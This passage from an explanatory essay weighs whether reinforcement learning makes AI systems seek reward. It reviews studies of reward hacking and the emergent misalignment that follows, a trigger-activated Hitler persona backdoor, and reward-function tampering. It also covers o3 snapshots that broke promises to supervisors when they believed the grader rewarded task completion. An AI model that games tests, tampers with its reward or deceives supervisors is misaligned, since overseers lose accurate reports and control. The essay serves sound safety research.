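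Without the added line, models that learned to game the tests also behaved worse in other situations. Jose and Stastny measured this with simulated conversations and two scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking the law. The models' combined misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs. With the added line, models still gamed the tests, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to do so.

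They also tried giving permission in advance, by training the model before reinforcement learning on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. After learning to game the tests, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no permission. Getting the model to endorse a description of the behaviour beforehand did not replace having that description in the prompt during the updates.

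Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to break a link between cheating and general badness that the model had already learned in its original training. Similar documents did create a new link, between gaming tests and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. These results come from one model and one training environment, and Jose and Stastny say that larger-scale document training might work better.

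Not every experiment has found a benefit from the prompt itself. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by UK AI Security Institute staff that found no measurable benefit. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models from two other open-weight families. The models learned to game tests fairly reliably but became broadly misaligned only in some runs and on some measures. In the highlighted runs where the prompt described the hacks, overall misalignment was only about 4 to 6%. Average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked the model to hack, although inoculation should reduce it. Replying to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this result.

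A more serious criticism is that the inoculation prompt may hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that gives a model a hidden Hitler persona, triggered by a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when that instruction was present. Adding a training prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs, as long as the later test had no system prompt. But when the researchers put the training prompt back, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Even a prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates.

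This is roughly what one should expect if the prompt is part of the situation, because a prompt present in every training example is a conspicuous feature of that situation. But the model matches the prompt surprisingly loosely, since a few shared words can be enough.

Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised training, and they give reasons why reinforcement learning might do better. Anthropic had reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false trivia answers, misaligned replies under the original training prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself rather than another model. When they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning included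 and 6.3% with it removed. Both changes reduced the hidden misalignment but didn't eliminate it. They also suspect that gaming a test is less strongly tied to bad behavior in general than a Nazi persona is, and so easier to excuse. They left testing with full reinforcement learning to future work.

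## Rewards the agent never tries, and whether it comes to want reward

Pope's last example, as Lang and colleagues record it, is cocaine, which may be very rewarding and easy to get. A system that decides not to try it never experiences the reward, so training never reinforces taking it. What gets reinforced therefore depends on exploration, which means trying actions the agent does not yet favour.

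Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between its usual activity, worth 1, and the drug, worth 100, and takes the drug with probability one in a million. The chance that it tries the drug at least once in 1,000 episodes is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}\approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of runs, training produces exactly the network it would have produced if the drug had been worth nothing. The policy gradient formula does include the drug, because it averages over everything the policy might do. But an actual run works from a sample, and the drug isn't in it.

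This changes quickly once the agent tries the drug. If we model the agent as we did the rubbish-collecting robot, with one adjustable number and the logistic function, and use a step size of 0.1, the first try raises the probability of taking the drug from one in a million to about 2%. The agent will then probably take the drug again within a hundred episodes, and the second try raises the probability above 99%.

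The protection also weakens as training gets longer. Over 10 million episodes, the same agent would try the drug ten times on average, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 22,000.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Some algorithms do find rewards that nobody has sampled. Value iteration starts with a complete map of the environment, including every reward in it. It keeps an estimated value for each state and repeatedly updates the estimates:

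$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the drug is in a distant city. At home, the agent can have dinner with friends, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, or it can go to the airport and fly to the city. With γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the drug's value spreads backwards:

| Update | Value of being in the city | Value of being at the airport | Value of being at home |
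|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | 81 |

After three updates, the best policy is to skip dinner and leave for the airport, although nobody has taken the drug.

Turner uses much the same story in his 2022 essay. Convergence theorems give conditions under which an algorithm will reach the best policy for its reward function. If they applied to people, he argues, your learning algorithm could force you to become a drug addict. Methods that learn by trial and error, such as Q-learning, have no model of their environment, so their guarantees require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything even once would soon kill itself, and concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit".

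That seems right for a robot in a kitchen, but it is less convincing for software that trains in a simulator, where a fatal mistake only ends the episode. Without the theorems, an agent isn't guaranteed to find a particular reward, but it may still find it easily.

### Agents that can predict a reward

An agent that plans doesn't need to try the drug if it can predict the drug's effects. Lang raises this in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, using the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to search for good moves. He notes that MuZero seems to choose actions because it predicts that they lead to high value.

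The pseudonymous writer gwern raised a similar objection with Turner about AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go and chess. AlphaZero searches through future moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner replied that learning these estimates from reward doesn't make the whole system care about reward. It could instead pursue something correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would concede the point if AlphaZero's performance came mostly from searching directly on the reward signal.

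Gwern answered that deeper search corrects the network's errors until only the true reward matters. When Go programs of this kind are ahead, they give up territory to make victory safer, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin. This is good evidence that they aren't pursuing territory. But winning and receiving the reward are the same event in Go, so we can't tell from this behavior which of the two they are pursuing.

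Another of gwern's objections applies even to the model-free methods that Turner's essay covers. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and the left one usually gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a network without memory to pull the left lever, and the network will keep pulling it even if the rewards swap after training. But a network with memory that is trained on many such swaps, with its past rewards as input, can learn to change levers after a few failures, with no further training.

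For instance, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the prior chance that they have been swapped is one in a thousand. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 1,024, making a swap slightly more likely than not. If the input also shows which lever is currently the good one, the network can learn to switch without failing first. A method that only adjusts the probabilities of actions can therefore produce a network that changes its actions when the reward moves.

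Turner mainly answers the worry about foresight by arguing that foresight can also protect an agent, as when the rubbish-collecting AI leaves its reward button alone. He thinks such foresight is why people usually don't seek out artificial reward. But in a footnote he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That guess is in tension with his answer, though he is unsure how pleasure relates to reward in the brain.

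Pope adds in another footnote that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. He classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, though the difference may not matter much to the people who lose control of the button.

### Lang's curious agent

Lang also describes an agent that ends up setting its own reward because it is curious. Eight things have to be true of it:

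1. Training brings it to the level of artificial general intelligence.
2. It has a strong exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying new things.
3. It learns to divide the world into many abstract concepts.
4. It understands that reinforcement learning is training it.
5. It thereby learns about its "reward register", where the computer stores its reward.
6. The exploration bonus makes it curious about setting the register to a high value.
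7. It is intelligent and powerful enough to do so.
8. Its curiosity suppresses the thought that the resulting update would change its goals.

Lang admits the story depends on all eight, but finds each reasonable enough to make such an agent plausible. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 17% chance, or 0.4% if each had a 50% chance. He leaves it to researchers to decide whether their reasons for working on the problem still hold.

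The exploration bonus reverses the effect in Pope's example, because it rewards the agent for trying what it has so far avoided. Curiosity also suppresses the agent's thought that its goals would change, so it lacks the foresight that Turner relies on. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. This would help with an agent that presses the button by accident early in training, but Lang's agent finds the register late and changes it on purpose.

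### What language models bring to training

Experiments on language models in 2025 gave some support to Lang's opening thought that perhaps the reward doesn't matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Coin-flip rewards push a plain policy gradient in no direction on average, so they attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on each update that they think favours existing habits. One of these habits, reasoning in program code, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the gain to memorised test questions instead. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, and on newly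 generated arithmetic only correct rewards gave steady gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They also found gains in other model families, which memorisation alone doesn't explain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two snapshots of one model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so they emphasise what the starting model can already nearly do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, calls the question open. The results support Lang's thought only in part, because random rewards did little for some models and harmed others, and his board game needs a reward that tracks winning. But they suggest that a model's existing habits can matter nearly as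 much as what the reward measures.

A language model also has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, because it has been trained on text about it. In 2022, Turner guessed that an agent would form habits concerning the task first, assuming that it wouldn't know about reward early in training. He has since withdrawn this argument, because a language model may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He had acknowledged in his essay that he hadn't analysed this case.

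Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward, and that developers could probably make a model prioritise reward if they tried. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously.

### Wanting reward and gaming a specification

As language models began to cheat on coding tests, people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed, then remembered that the essay wasn't about this kind of cheating. He argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. The other is optimizing for the reward itself, such as overwriting the reward function so that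 it always returns the largest possible number. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

He doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof of the other behaviour. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might value reward for its own sake, but it might also want reward as a means to something else, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be imitating what it has read about AIs.

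Turner's evidence on tampering is a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues tried to lead versions of Claude step by step towards editing their own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was obviously broken. This is good evidence that those models had little tendency to tamper, but it is less reassuring about further training. The rate is about 1 in 4,100, some 240 times the rate in the cocaine example. If that rate held in a training run that rewarded tampering, 10,000 episodes would have about a 91% chance of including at least one case to reinforce.

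Turner has also set out what would prove his prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish a demonstration that a system trained with reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

- **Choice:** when it must choose between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, in a diverse set of situations.
- **Origin:** the behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward and no training on examples of doing so.
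- **Target:** it tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test so far is a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the model believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with what the developers want.

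They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and training manuals. In one version, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

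$$\text{grader gap}=P(\text{comprehension}\mid\text{grader prefers it})-P(\text{comprehension}\mid\text{grader prefers loops})$$

If the first copy used comprehensions 93% of the time and the second 7%, the gap would be 86 percentage points. The documents never show an AI following anyone's preference, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The documents need to mention a rival to the grader because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users like whatever the grader likes. Putting the same claims in a prompt works less well because models may disbelieve them or recognise a test.

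Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attributed this mostly to that model's weak training.

They then tested four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' preference for the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law increased during the run, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

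The change in honesty was larger. In one evaluation, the model could finish a coding task only by using a tool that it had to promise its supervisor never to use.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. A second evaluation, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

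Finally, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention the cheating method, so a narrow habit of editing test files doesn't explain the increase.

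These results make Pope's cocaine example less reassuring for language models. The models got no reward for list comprehensions during the document training, but they learned from the documents that graders like list comprehensions and changed how they wrote code. Similarly, gwern's network could switch levers once its input identified the one that gave reward.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Because fine-tuning creates a new model, they also have to assume that the fine-tuning changed the intended beliefs and little else.

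### Whether the study meets Turner's conditions

The study is most relevant to the question of how an agent might come to want reward. Nobody told the o3 snapshots to maximise reward or trained them on examples of doing so, but their sensitivity to the grader grew during reinforcement learning.

It does less well on choice. Coding style doesn't test this condition, because the program works either way. The 87% figure is above Turner's threshold but doesn't count, because the model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, so breaking the promise got it both the reward and the finished task. The 9% figure is more relevant, because those documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The late snapshot left the task unfinished about 91% of the time. That looks like choosing reward over the task, but an honest model would also keep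 its promise, and the early snapshot avoided breaking it 76% of the time. The evidence also comes from only two scenarios, which are not a diverse set.

The o3 results don't have the right target, since a model that changes its quotation marks to please a grader isn't interfering with the grader. Redwood's models are a harder case, because they edited the tests that decided their reward. To check that they still cheated, Højmark and colleagues gave them problems with an added test that no honest solution could pass. These problems pose a choice like the one Turner describes, but they cover only one kind of task, and training had directly rewarded the models for this kind of cheating.

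So the study doesn't refute Turner's prediction by his own conditions. But those conditions are narrower than his 2022 definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that an agent choose reward over the task. He still says that an agent can optimise for reward without tampering. A model that abandoned its work whenever the grader favoured something else would fit that definition, but it wouldn't refute his prediction unless it also tried to influence the reward signal.

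Højmark and colleagues don't separate models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner's 2022 prediction was only about valuing reward for its own sake, so even a large grader gap is compatible with it. He has made a separate prediction about whether any reward optimizer that does appear would get its behaviour from reinforcement learning itself or from stereotypes about AI in its training data. One way to settle that would be to repeat the result in a model trained without any text about AI, but this would be difficult with a method that relies on the model already having a concept of a grader.
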